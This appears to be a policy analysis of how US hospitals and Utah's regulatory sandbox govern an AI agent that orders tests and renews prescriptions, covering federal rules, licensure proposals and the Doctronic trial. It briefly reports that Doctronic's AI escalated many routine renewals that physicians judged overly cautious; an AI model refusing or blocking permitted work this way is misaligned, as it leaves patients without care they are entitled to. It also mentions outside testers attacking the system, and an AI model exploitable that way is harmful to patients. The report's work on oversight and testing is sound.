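Most of these steps come from the Medicare and Medicaid conditions of participation. Under section 482.12 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the governing body decides which categories of practitioner may join the medical staff and appoints its members. Under section 482.22, the medical staff examines candidates' credentials and appraises members periodically. As a result, a practitioner with privileges provides or orders all patient care, according to *Medicare Conditions of Participation (CoPs) Specific to the Hospital Medical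 Staff* (2020) from NAMSS, the association for people who run credentialing offices.

The Joint Commission requires the supervised first period. It rewrote its hospital standards for 2026 and removed more than 700 requirements, but Martin (2026) finds in *Behind the Bylaws* that its core expectations of medical staffs have not changed. Lawsuits also made hospitals more careful. Olszyk describes a 1981 case in which a patient who was left with a paralysed leg learned that other hospitals had already restricted the surgeon.

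### Why an agent cannot apply

Section 482.22 limits the medical staff to doctors and, where state law and the governing body allow, other physicians and "non-physician practitioners". A board could not simply declare the renewal agent a non-physician practitioner, because eligibility depends on state scope-of-practice laws, which describe what licensed people may do. Section 482.12 also requires hospitals to select staff on individual character, competence, training, experience and judgement. A hospital would struggle to define an agent's character, though it can test the agent's competence.

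Many hospitals have an AI committee, but *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a book chapter, observes that most academic medical centres designed their AI governance for software that gives advice. Their committees ask how to validate a model's output and how to show it to a clinician. A committee can answer both questions well without deciding who authorised the agent to act.

### Whose order is it?

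Several rules require a person to take responsibility for the renewal agent's order for a potassium test. Section 482.24(c) requires the ordering practitioner, or another practitioner responsible for the patient, to date, time and promptly authenticate every order. For outpatients, section 482.54 requires the order to come from a practitioner who is responsible for the patient's care and licensed in the state. Federal laboratory rules allow testing only at the request of an "authorized person", defined as an individual whom state law permits to order tests. Medicare generally pays for a test only if the practitioner treating the patient ordered it.

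An EHR can appear to satisfy all of these rules by entering the name of the patient's doctor on the order, but the record is misleading if the doctor doesn't know about the order. The conditions of participation apply to clinics that operate as departments of a hospital but not to independent practices, which must still follow the laboratory, payment and state rules.

#### A clinician's signature

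The simplest approach is for the agent to prepare the order and a clinician to sign it before it takes effect. The order is then the clinician's, just as it would be if a nurse had drafted it. If 150 of the 1,000 weekly requests need a blood test, signing the orders at 30 seconds each takes 75 minutes a week.

Having a doctor sign an agent's order afterwards is much weaker oversight than requiring the signature first. Hospitals accept late signatures on verbal orders, and *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Reform of Hospital and Critical Access Hospital Conditions* (Federal Register, 2012) replaced CMS's 48-hour limit for them with whatever state law requires. But a doctor who gives a verbal order makes the decision before signing. If an agent orders a blood test on Monday and a doctor first sees the order on Tuesday, no practitioner made the decision, and the patient may already have given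 blood.

#### A standing protocol

A standing order is an instruction that staff may apply to any patient who fits its terms, such as one that lets nurses give flu vaccines. Section 482.24(c)(3) allows written and electronic standing orders on four conditions:

- the medical staff and the hospital's nursing and pharmacy leaders approve them
- they are consistent with nationally recognised, evidence-based guidelines
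- the same groups review them regularly for usefulness and safety
- a responsible practitioner promptly authenticates each use in the patient's record

This protocol is the best legal basis for letting the agent order an overdue test without waiting for a clinician. The medical staff would decide in advance that anyone taking lisinopril needs a potassium test every 12 months, and the agent would apply the rule. The 150 signatures would still be required, but they could come after the order instead of before. In an earlier letter, CMS said that the timing of this paperwork should not delay an effective response to an emergency, but a routine renewal gives no such reason to postpone the signature.

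It is less clear whether software may start a standing order. CMS assumes in its guidance that nurses and other staff will start these orders. It does not allow a hospital to require staff to make clinical decisions outside their scope of practice, and the agent has no scope of practice. If the agent only compares two dates, it is hard to distinguish from the electronic standing orders the rule already permits. But deciding to test early after reading that a patient has been vomiting for a week would be a clinical decision that the protocol did not specify.

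An agent's protocol should list the data the agent may use, the tests it may order and the patients it must leave to a clinician. A health system should not assume that an existing protocol for nurses covers the agent. The people who approved that protocol relied on nurses to use their training to fill its gaps, for instance by noticing that a patient's message mentions a pregnancy.

Drugs are more restricted than tests. Under section 482.23(c), an authorised practitioner must sign drug orders, except those for flu and pneumococcal vaccines. The same section lets staff give drugs under a standing order that meets the four conditions. These rules cover drugs given in the hospital, but whether a pharmacy may fill the lisinopril renewal depends mainly on state prescribing law.

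#### Equipment or a contracted service

A hospital can also treat the agent as equipment, like an infusion pump. The conditions of participation require hospitals to keep equipment safe, which is a useful duty to apply to software. Treating the agent as equipment doesn't resolve the question about the order, though, because a pump delivers a dose that a practitioner has already ordered.

A contracted service is a closer fit. Section 482.12(e) makes the governing body responsible for services that outside companies provide, and requires it to ensure that they are safe and effective and to keep a list of them with their scope. The renewal agent belongs on that list, at least so that the board knows it exists. But a software developer, unlike a contracted radiology or dialysis service, usually does not supply its own licensed practitioners.

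Some developers may offer to employ doctors who sign the agent's orders. CMS explains in its guidance to inspectors that a hospital may rely on a telemedicine company's credentialing of its practitioners if the hospital's bylaws provide for it. The orders would then belong to those doctors, who would also need a licence in the patient's state. The hospital should ask how many orders each doctor signs in an hour, because a doctor who signs 400 is not making a separate decision about each one.

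For the renewal agent, a hospital could sensibly combine a standing protocol for overdue tests, a clinician's signature before each renewal, and an entry on the list of contracted services. No rule requires this combination, but it would let the hospital trace each of the agent's actions to a practitioner's decision.

### State law on medicine and prescribing

The authority to regulate medical practice belongs to the states, as the Federation of State Medical Boards explains (quoted in LexBlog). FDA clearance therefore does not license an agent to practise. States usually define the practice of medicine broadly enough to include diagnosing, treating and prescribing, and most make it a crime to practise without a licence.

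Nobody can prosecute a program, so the legal risk falls on the people and companies that develop or use it. A prosecutor could argue that the developer or the health system is practising medicine through the software, and a board could discipline a doctor for helping an unlicensed party to practise. Some states also bar ordinary companies from practising medicine or employing doctors to do so, which adds to the developer's risk.

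A health system would have a weak argument if it claimed that a doctor had delegated prescription renewals to an agent. Texas, for example, lets physicians delegate medical acts to "a qualified and properly trained person" whom they supervise, and an agent is not a person. The health system could more easily defend the agent as the doctor's tool, but then the doctor is the one renewing the prescription and needs to know about it.

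Federal law also applies to prescribing. Section 503(b) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act generally lets pharmacists dispense a prescription drug only if it was prescribed by a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer it. State law decides who qualifies, and some states let pharmacists renew drugs under an agreement with a doctor. The Healthy Technology Act would let AI qualify as a practitioner under this section only if the state had authorised it to prescribe and the FDA had authorised the product. Even if Congress passed the bill, the renewal agent could not prescribe in a state that had not authorised it to do so.

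### State laws on AI

Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, counts more than 250 state bills under consideration in 2026 that would affect AI. The laws below are the most relevant to a clinical agent among those already in force.

| Law | What it requires | Effect on the renewal agent |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | A message with clinical information that generative AI wrote must include a notice and tell the patient how to reach a human, unless a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed it | A message about a high potassium result needs the notice, but one about an appointment time does not |
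| Texas SB 1188 | Practitioners who use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment must review all records created with it and tell their patients | Checking only a sample of renewal proposals would probably not be enough |
| Texas HB 149 | Providers must tell patients that they use AI in a service or treatment by the date they first provide it, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency | Patients need notice before or with the first renewal |
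| California SB 1120 | A doctor or other qualified professional must make an insurer's decision to deny care as medically unnecessary | None, but it limits an insurer's agent that reviews the same patient's claims |

AB 3030 lets a health system drop the AI notice from a message once a clinician has reviewed it. The legislature may not have intended it, but this exception gives hospitals an incentive to rely on cursory reviews, since a hurried click may pass for a review. The patient then gets neither the notice nor much human attention. Keeping the notice on every clinical message takes little effort and avoids the problem.

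The Texas review rule comes closest to regulating an agent's work, but it applies to records and does not clearly require a practitioner to review them before the agent acts. A doctor could review test orders the agent placed on Monday on Tuesday, if the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records allow it.

### Credentialing the renewal agent

A hospital can use the steps of credentialing for an AI agent without treating it as a practitioner. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) proposes a national licence for clinical AI, with a local stage that a hospital could adopt now. In the version Penn LDI sets out, a hospital's AI governance committee vets the software, grants it local privileges, monitors its quality and revokes a privilege if results fall below a threshold. The medical staff should have a strong say on that committee, since they have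 to approve the agent's standing orders anyway.

#### Version and origin

Just as a hospital checks a doctor's identity and history, it should record the agent's developer and version, the foundation model and its version, the instructions the developer gave the model, the tools the agent can call, and the FDA status of each function. Changing any of these can change how the agent behaves.

The hospital also needs to know how the agent has performed elsewhere. The National Practitioner Data Bank covers people and organisations, not software, so the hospital has to call the developer's other customers. It should ask them which functions they have switched off and why, and the developer should not choose all the customers it calls.

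#### Tested competence

A doctor comes to a hospital with exam results and years of supervised cases. The agent's developer will also have test results, but they may not apply to patients at a different hospital. Alon Bergman, a health economist who spoke to Penn LDI, considers local validation essential. He cites the Epic Sepsis Model, which did not perform as well at every hospital as its vendor had reported.

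The hospital could run the agent on several hundred of its own past renewal requests, in a copy of the EHR where orders have no effect. It should add difficult cases, such as a pregnant patient, a potassium result from 14 months ago and an old note about swollen lips. Each difficult case needs many runs, because an agent that gets a case wrong one time in ten will still pass five runs in a row 59% of the time (0.9⁵), but twenty in a row only 12% of the time.

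#### Named tasks

The agent's privileges should be a short list of acts, each with its limits. For example:

- order potassium and kidney function tests for adults who take a drug on the protocol's list
- send patients practical messages about those tests, from approved templates
- propose renewal at the same dose, for a clinician to approve
- escalate any patient who is pregnant, is on dialysis or has a result outside the protocol's range

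The list should match the tools in the data contract and the permissions in the EHR. Otherwise the committee may forbid dose changes while the agent's account still allows them.

#### Supervised start

New doctors work under observation, and the agent should too. For the agent's first 300 requests, a clinician could review the chart before seeing its answer and approve every test order, message and renewal before it takes effect. The committee should decide in advance which errors would stop the trial, because staff may be tempted to excuse them once they rely on the software.

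Clinicians may learn during this period that the agent is unfit, but finding no serious errors would not prove that it is safe. Even if they find none in 300 proposals, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1%.

#### Periodic re-evaluation

A 24-month interval suits a person whose abilities change slowly, but the agent should repeat its entry test every few months and whenever its version or the protocol changes. The committee should also give each privilege an expiry date, so that the agent loses it unless someone makes the case for renewal.

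#### Withdrawal

The hospital should name the people who can switch off the agent at any hour. No hearing is required for software, so they can switch it off on suspicion and investigate later. But this is realistic only if staff can take over the agent's work. At five minutes each, 1,000 requests a week would take 83 hours, or about two full-time employees. A hospital that has cut those jobs will hesitate to switch off a faulty agent.

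### Where the analogy breaks

Every copy of an agent makes the same mistake, whereas a doctor who misunderstands a drug harms only that doctor's patients, and colleagues with different training may notice. Suppose an update causes the renewal agent to misread one laboratory's date format in 2% of requests. If that affected 20 patients a week in one health system, it would affect 1,000 a week across 50 systems of that size. Peer review usually examines one case at a time, but when an agent makes a mistake, reviewers should search for every patient whose chart has the same feature.

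Hospitals also credential clinicians on the assumption that the person they reviewed is the person who will treat patients. A developer, however, can replace an agent overnight under the same product name. Privileges should therefore belong to a specific version and lapse if the developer installs another without the hospital's approval. The hospital can enforce this by contract, but only if the developer learns when the agent's foundation model changes.

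A doctor's competence at one task is good evidence of competence at similar ones, because the same training supports both. Olszyk recommends that hospitals grant doctors broad "core privileges" and avoid long lists of procedures. For agents, it is safer to approve each task separately. An agent that renews lisinopril correctly may do badly with lithium, which needs different blood tests and is toxic at slightly too high a dose. Hospitals need to test an agent on each drug, which makes credentialing it slower than the comparison with doctors suggests.

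Sanctions are the weakest part of the analogy. A surgeon who fears losing a career has a reason to be careful, but threatening to suspend the renewal agent doesn't change how it behaves. Suspension still protects patients, but deterrence has to target the developer through refunds, lost contracts and public reports of failures.

### The American Medical Association's framework

In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) released a governance framework for agents that take on clinical functions. Its central principle, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*, is the one in that title. Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, adds that an agent must also maintain high-quality performance. The framework poses four questions, which Vaidya summarises as covering the tasks an agent may perform,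 the situations in which it may perform them and who is accountable for its actions. Bruce reports that the questions are meant to guide liability and licensure. The AMA followed up at the end of the month with a more detailed breakdown of responsibility, which Muoio (2026) describes in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*

This approach is sound because it ties authority to a task and a situation rather than to a product. The credentialing file described above would address most of the concerns in the framework. Under it, the renewal agent may order two tests for adults on listed drugs, and a named doctor is responsible for the protocol.

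The evidence requirement would currently be hard to meet because Xu and colleagues found so little evidence for the clinical agents they mapped. A hospital that applied the principle strictly could use almost none of them. It could still run supervised pilots, which will have to produce most of the missing evidence. The AMA also cannot compel hospitals or developers to follow the framework.

The AMA's demand for evidence would be reasonable whoever made it, so it is a weak objection that the AMA represents doctors, who may lose work to these agents. The Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours less regulation, raises a similar concern in its model state bill, the *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), which includes a finding that rules must not protect the economic interests of human incumbents.

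It has more force against the AMA's position that doctors must stay in charge. In June 2026 the AMA's House of Delegates called for laws requiring that AI tools "be used at the direction of the treating physician", according to a news report reposted as *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026). *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a JAMA opinion article hosted by the investment firm Khosla Ventures, disputes the view that doctors working with AI will provide the best care. As an investor in AI, the firm has its own interest in that conclusion. If giving AI authority requires evidence, requiring a doctor to direct each task should too.

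The AMA has since made it policy that AI cannot hold a physician's licence, as it explains in *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*. This is compatible with the October framework, because an agent could earn permission for particular tasks without legally becoming a doctor.

### Proposals to license clinical AI

Bressman and colleagues argue that the FDA's device process works best for narrow tools from a single manufacturer. A generative product may combine a foundation model from one company, fine-tuning by another and plug-ins from a third, with no clear line of accountability. The group proposes licensing such products much as states license nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who work with varying degrees of supervision.

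Under their plan, a product would first pass technical tests of defined competencies, the equivalent of board exams. The FDA has since suggested a similar "competency-based" assessment. The product would then work under supervision in accredited "implementation centers", as a resident does. Its licence would state which functions it may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. The developer would rerun updated tests and report clinical results every year. A digital licensing board could put a product on probation, require changes or revoke its licence, and would publish its decisions in a database. They would prefer a federal board, but if that isn't possible, the FDA could keep the premarket assessment and state medical boards could handle discipline.

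*A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, 2026) proposes licensing agents that make care decisions without a clinician reviewing each case. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman gives the example of an AI system at a rural clinic that has lost its doctors. The system would have to at least match the median recent human score on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam, then complete a supervised period. Its licence would cover a defined scope in that setting and last one or two years. The system might be allowed to take histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician. Developers' fees would fund a new federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight, whose certification would bind the states.

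The exam requirement is the least convincing part. Exams work for doctors because someone who can answer the questions has usually also learned to examine patients and follow up results. Language models reached passing scores on medical licensing questions in 2023, yet even the best model that Liu and colleagues tested in 2026 failed more than half of its EHR tasks. The supervised period would reveal much more about an agent than the exam would.

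Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, call the licensure proposal by Bressman and colleagues "a clever thought experiment" and list what it leaves unresolved. Someone would still have to assess each model's potential for harm before deployment, so some central regulation would probably remain. Responsibility for errors is still a "thorny question". Medical boards know how to license clinicians, but it is uncertain whether anyone could assemble the expertise to license AI. This last objection is especially strong if state boards are to handle discipline, because their procedures depend on complaints about individuals. A licence would also help little when a model changes every few weeks, unless the board tested each version.

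*Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care Delivery* opposes any licence for AI products to practise independently and prefers new, voluntary routes through device regulation. This would avoid a second regulator, but a device regulator does not decide who may practise medicine, so it would still be unclear whose order it is when the agent places one.

Two model bills would go further than the academic proposals. The Cicero Institute's bill would have states issue separate licences for informational and autonomous roles, with risk tiers based on the patient's condition. The *Clinical AI Services Act* from ALEC, a group of mostly conservative state legislators and companies, would make autonomous AI a new class of healthcare provider with state-funded payment. If a state enacted either bill, the renewal agent could gain a legal status it now lacks. But ALEC's bill also separates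 professional clinical services from commercial medical devices. A state cannot change what counts as a device under federal law, so an agent that renewed prescriptions under a state licence would still need FDA authorisation.

Bergman advises states to leave the certification of clinical competence to a federal office and concentrate on scope of practice, supervision, enforcement, transparency and insurance coverage. Developers would then avoid 50 different exams, but Congress would have to create the office first. Bressman accepts that states will experiment before then, through temporary waivers like the one Utah has granted for prescription renewals, and asks them to set clear standards instead of letting developers choose the terms.

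## Utah's trial of an AI that renews prescriptions

Utah was the first state to let an AI system take part in renewing prescriptions, under a temporary agreement that suspends parts of the state's licensing law. The system belongs to Doctronic, a company that deals directly with patients through its website, outside any hospital. Its main business is a free chatbot that discusses symptoms and offers a $39 video visit with a doctor. No hospital board or medical staff approves what the AI does, and the AI does not start with a patient's hospital chart. Despite these differences, the trial is the closest real counterpart to the renewal agent, and the state has published the trial's terms, drug list and some results.

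### What the state agreed not to enforce

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run a regulatory sandbox, in which the state sets a rule aside for one company for a limited time and studies the results. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that enforces the rule must also sign off on setting it aside, and only the legislature or that agency can change the rule itself.

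Doctronic, the office and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed their agreement in October 2025, although the published text is still called the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026). For 12 months, the Division promised not to enforce:

- the ban on unlicensed practice, when Doctronic's AI authorises a renewal
- some telehealth rules, including the duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient
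- the rules on unprofessional conduct, against a clinician whose only part in a renewal is to be the named prescriber and who has no direct contact with the patient

In the third promise, the Division agrees not to enforce physician licensing standards against a doctor who only puts their name on the AI's decision. This weakens one of the state's main assurances. The office says that a licensed physician's name is on every renewal and that the licensing standards for those physicians are "untouched", but the standards still exist without being enforced in this case.

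The agreement leaves federal law, privacy law and patients' right to sue in place. Doctronic must also obtain any federal permission it needs.

### How a renewal works

Doctronic's proposal, which forms part of the agreement, sets out the steps:

1. The patient proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The AI checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network that holds pharmacy dispensing records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it escalates the case to a physician.
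3. It asks the patient about the condition, side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and any laboratory tests the drug requires.
4. It applies clinical guidelines, then either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates.

The pharmacist can see that an AI produced the renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. The AI may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

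For lisinopril, the renewal agent would look up the last potassium result in the chart. Doctronic's AI relies mainly on what the patient tells it, and patients often don't know which tests they had or what the results were. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the related objection that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, but the AI cannot.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) describes the state's decision not to require medical records. The state decided that Doctronic should instead encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video visit, and record why any patient declines both. The office argued that a strict requirement would shut out patients with no regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. It also pointed out that busy clinics often approve renewals with little review, and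 that Utah pharmacists may already dispense a 30-day emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation.

Those comparisons are fair, but the office's other argument is wrong. It wrote that records would add little because the drug list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The signed list of 192 drugs includes lisinopril, spironolactone and furosemide, which call for potassium and kidney tests, and levothyroxine, which calls for thyroid tests. In the same memo, the office proposes a blood test for patients on chlorthalidone, which is also on the list.

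The memo also proposed tighter rules for the riskier drugs. Before each renewal of the anti-clotting drugs apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the AI would ask the patient about bleeding, new painkillers and planned procedures. Any "yes" would go to a physician. Patients on these drugs would need current laboratory results on file. The office has since removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and a headache pill containing butalbital from the list, which leaves 190 drugs.

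### Three phases of review

Accounts of the review schedule differ, partly because the state changed it. Under the signed agreement, physicians check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy. From then on, they check 5–10% of renewals each month.

The 250-prescription threshold originally applied to all drugs combined. The office later amended the agreement so that each group of medications moves to the second phase separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. If the groups are the nine classes in the drug list, physicians will check at least 2,250 renewals in advance. This is an improvement, because 250 renewals of allergy tablets don't show whether the AI renews blood thinners safely. But it only partly solves the problem, because a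 group could still reach 250 almost entirely through renewals of its safest drugs. The cardiovascular class, for example, covers both statins and spironolactone.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in the second phase. But the agreement requires review of every case in that phase, and the office's list of later changes does not mention a reduction.

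The agreement lists measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no score that Doctronic must reach. The state therefore began the trial without a published standard for ending prior review.

### The first five months

Utah published results for the first five months in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information. The AI declined to renew in 28% of cases and escalated them, and physicians considered 31% of those escalations overly cautious. For every 100 requests, this works out as follows:

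| AI's decision | First physician's view | Requests per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 6 |
| Escalate | Agreed | 19 |
| Escalate | Overly cautious | 9 |

The first physician therefore agreed with the AI in about 85 cases out of 100. Most of the remaining cases were unnecessary escalations, which took time but rarely hurt anyone. The six renewals that a physician would not yet have approved matter more. At the same rate of disagreement, about 65 of the 720 renewals that the renewal agent proposes each week would be in doubt.

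A second physician reviewed the disputed renewals and usually agreed with the AI. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate, which leaves about two renewals per 100 requests that neither found appropriate. But the second physician reviewed only renewals the first had questioned, so this step could only raise the agreement rate. A second review of the 66 undisputed renewals might have turned up more objections.

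The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, who had an interest in the trial's success. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis of kidney disease, the AI and the physician would both miss it and count as agreeing. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give the number of cases, so it's impossible to tell how much chance affected the percentages.

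Utah officials reported in *Healthcare AI*, their slides for the medical board, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. Agreement between reviewers is a better benchmark than perfect agreement, because doctors differ over renewals. The result would be more convincing if the reviewers had decided each case before seeing the AI's answer.

About three months into the trial, the office reported on its page for the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents. Where the AI disagreed with physicians, Doctronic had rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found possible vulnerabilities, but the office thought these were unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later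 phases.

Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That could prevent some of the nine unnecessary escalations, but the AI might also approve some of the 19 requests that physicians thought it was right to escalate. Doctronic should therefore repeat the first phase after any such change.

### The earlier figure of 99.2%

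In its proposal to the state, Doctronic cited a much higher agreement rate. Its researchers had compared the AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care video visits. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan "aligned" with the clinician's in 99.2%.

The most important difference is the task. An urgent-care plan deals with a new complaint, such as a sore throat, while a renewal depends on how a long-term illness and its treatment have changed since the last visit. The 500 cases therefore provide little evidence about renewals.

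The measure was probably also more lenient than the trial's, in which physicians could withhold agreement simply because they wanted another fact. In at least 18 of every 100 visits, the AI and the clinician reached different leading diagnoses, but their plans still counted as aligned. This could be because some illnesses have the same treatment or because "aligned" was defined loosely.

Perrone (2026) notes in the Associated Press report *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that company scientists wrote the study and nobody reviewed it independently. Eric Bressman, who co-wrote one of the licensing proposals for clinical AI, told Perrone that Utah should have asked for data on renewals before the launch. He is right, and the state could have got this data at little expense by running the AI on past renewal requests.

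### The medical board's objection

Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the trial only after it had begun. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the trial immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, because side effects, interactions and the right dose change. It added that patients who renew without assessment can stay on poor treatment for years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, gave Perrone the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

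The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a physician was still approving every renewal, that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the trial if Doctronic missed safety benchmarks. They called the board's role advisory and objected that its members had written the letter outside a public meeting.

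The reply justifies continuing the first phase but doesn't address the board's main concern, which is what happens once physicians stop checking renewals in advance. The board, however, compared the AI with a careful doctor, although many patients get a hurried approval from a clinic's inbox or no renewal at all. The trial could show which comparison is more accurate, but only if someone other than Doctronic checks the results against patients' charts.

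The state has since set up a working group with the board to review proposals, but the dispute continued. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internists, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight.

### Malpractice and the FDA

Doctronic's terms of service originally said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office objected to both terms in its May memo because Doctronic was in effect exercising clinical judgement. It proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about renewals.

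The office now says companies in the sandbox may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. They must also carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or set aside their own funds for claims, though neither determines who is at fault. Doctronic's 2025 agreement has no insurance clause, and the office does not list one among its later changes, so a patient's lawyer would want to see the policy.

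Utah can't waive federal device law, and software that renews prescriptions without review is probably a device. Doctronic's executives told Perrone they consider the AI part of medical practice, which states regulate, and would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Perrone describes the agency's approach as hands-off. An FDA spokesperson said the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots but was committed to encouraging innovation. Less than two weeks earlier, UpDoc had announced FDA clearance for its conversational insulin software, so the agency apparently does not count that product as a chatbot.

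A health system that copied Doctronic's model could not treat the FDA's silence as permission. It would be relying on the agency's current inclination not to intervene, without a written policy like the one that covers single recommendations.

### Legion Health and the newer trials

By April 2026 Utah had approved a second company, Legion Health, to renew prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. Its AI is not allowed to renew antipsychotics, benzodiazepines or any controlled substance. It must escalate the case if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a human.

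The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also set numerical targets for Legion. Physicians must agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements, and in more than 99% of the next 1,000, which allows at most nine. Doctronic's 91% would miss the first target.

Published targets stop a company from deciding afterwards that its results are good enough. But doctors reviewing Doctronic's renewals often disagreed with each other, so even a good human prescriber might not reach 98%. A target that high also pressures reviewers to agree, especially if the company employs them. Independent reviewers and a slightly lower target would provide better evidence.

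In October the state added three more trials. August AI will handle renewals, and Expect Fitness will provide pelvic floor therapy. Nolla Health goes furthest, because its AI will diagnose mild acne and issue first prescriptions for creams and gels. At first, two independent physicians must approve each prescription. Later phases require at least 95% agreement and no mandatory stops missed by the AI. Vaidya (2026) notes in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that the new trials could eventually provide treatment without human review.

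### Where the trial stands

Doctronic does not appear to have started renewing prescriptions without prior review. Its executives told Perrone in July that they expected to do so soon, but Fierce Healthcare found the trial still in its first phase after seven months, and the state has not announced a change since. The trial's original term ended in October 2026, but a commentary from 1 December, Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), describes the trial as still running, which suggests that the office extended it.

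Utah has begun an independent review of Doctronic's data but does not appear to have published it. Until it does, the only evidence is that the company's own reviewers agreed with its software during a phase when a physician could still stop any mistake.

Utah is drafting a permanent law. Nonalgorithmic reports that a draft bill of 24 November defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider's evaluation of a specific output before it reaches the patient. Checking only a sample, checking afterwards, or giving a clinician too many outputs to judge would not count. Doctronic's second and third phases include no meaningful review under that definition. The bill would allow systems without meaningful review only under a sandbox agreement, and no agreement could waive malpractice liability.

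The draft would also affect hospitals. It has a separate category for software that acts under an approved written protocol before a provider reviews the action, and such software would also need a sandbox agreement. The renewal agent's potassium orders seem to fit that description. A Utah hospital that now relies on a standing protocol for those orders could need the state's permission to continue.

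### What a health system could copy

Most of Utah's safeguards need no waiver. A health system could adopt these under existing law:

- a fixed drug list, with extra questions for blood thinners and other risky drugs
- a check of pharmacy records for newer prescriptions
- mandatory escalation for listed conditions, and whenever a patient asks for a human
- prior review of the first 250 renewals in each drug group, with a published target for agreement
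- a second physician for disputed cases, and for a sample of undisputed ones
- a direct line from the pharmacist to a responsible clinician
- a return to full prior review after a serious error, as Utah requires in its newer trials

A health system can also improve on Doctronic's version. The health system's agent can read the potassium result instead of asking about it, physicians outside the project can do the reviews, and staff can look up what happened to each patient three months later.

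Only the later phases depend on the waiver. Without it, a health system that released renewals before reviewing them would risk a charge of unlicensed practice, and a doctor who was the prescriber in name only would risk discipline. A health system without the waiver can use retrospective review and sampling only as additional checks on renewals that a clinician has already approved.

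## Choosing how much of an agent's work clinicians check

A health system has more freedom over the agent's test orders and messages than over its renewals. It also has to decide how thoroughly clinicians should review an item before approving it, because a five-second review can look the same in the record as a two-minute one.

### Four arrangements

**Prior review** means a clinician approves an action before it takes effect. It can't cover every step an agent takes. Checking each of the renewal agent's 10,000 weekly calls for 30 seconds would take 83 hours. In its report on a November 2025 workshop with health system, industry and government leaders, PHTI, an institute that evaluates health technology, also says that human review of each autonomous action does not scale. In practice, prior review covers the actions that change a patient's care, such as the 720 renewals the agent proposes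 each week.

**A delay** gives clinicians a set time, perhaps four hours, to stop an action before it takes effect. It takes up clinicians' time only when they look, but if nobody opens the queue, every error goes through. A delay is most useful when something prompts a clinician to look, such as a patient's reply that she is pregnant. It cannot replace approval of a renewal, because a clinician who did nothing has not made a decision.

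In **retrospective review of a sample**, clinicians check some of the agent's actions after they have taken effect. This lets them estimate how often the agent errs, but it directly protects only the patients whose cases are in the sample, and only if the clinician reviews those cases in time to prevent harm.

**Review of escalated cases only** leaves all other requests to the agent. PHTI uses the term "supervised autonomy" for a similar arrangement, in which software changes a patient's dose under an approved algorithm and clinicians intervene only when a safety threshold is crossed. Reviewing only escalated cases adds no reviewing time, because clinicians have to handle the agent's 280 weekly escalations under any arrangement, but it catches none of the errors in the other 720 requests.

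The table compares the four options for renewals, assuming that 0.5% of the agent's proposals are harmful and that reviewers recognise four in five of the harmful ones they see. Without a waiver, only prior review is lawful for renewals, so the other rows are for comparison.

| Arrangement | Clinician time per week | Harmful renewals caught, out of 3.6 per week |
|---|---|---|
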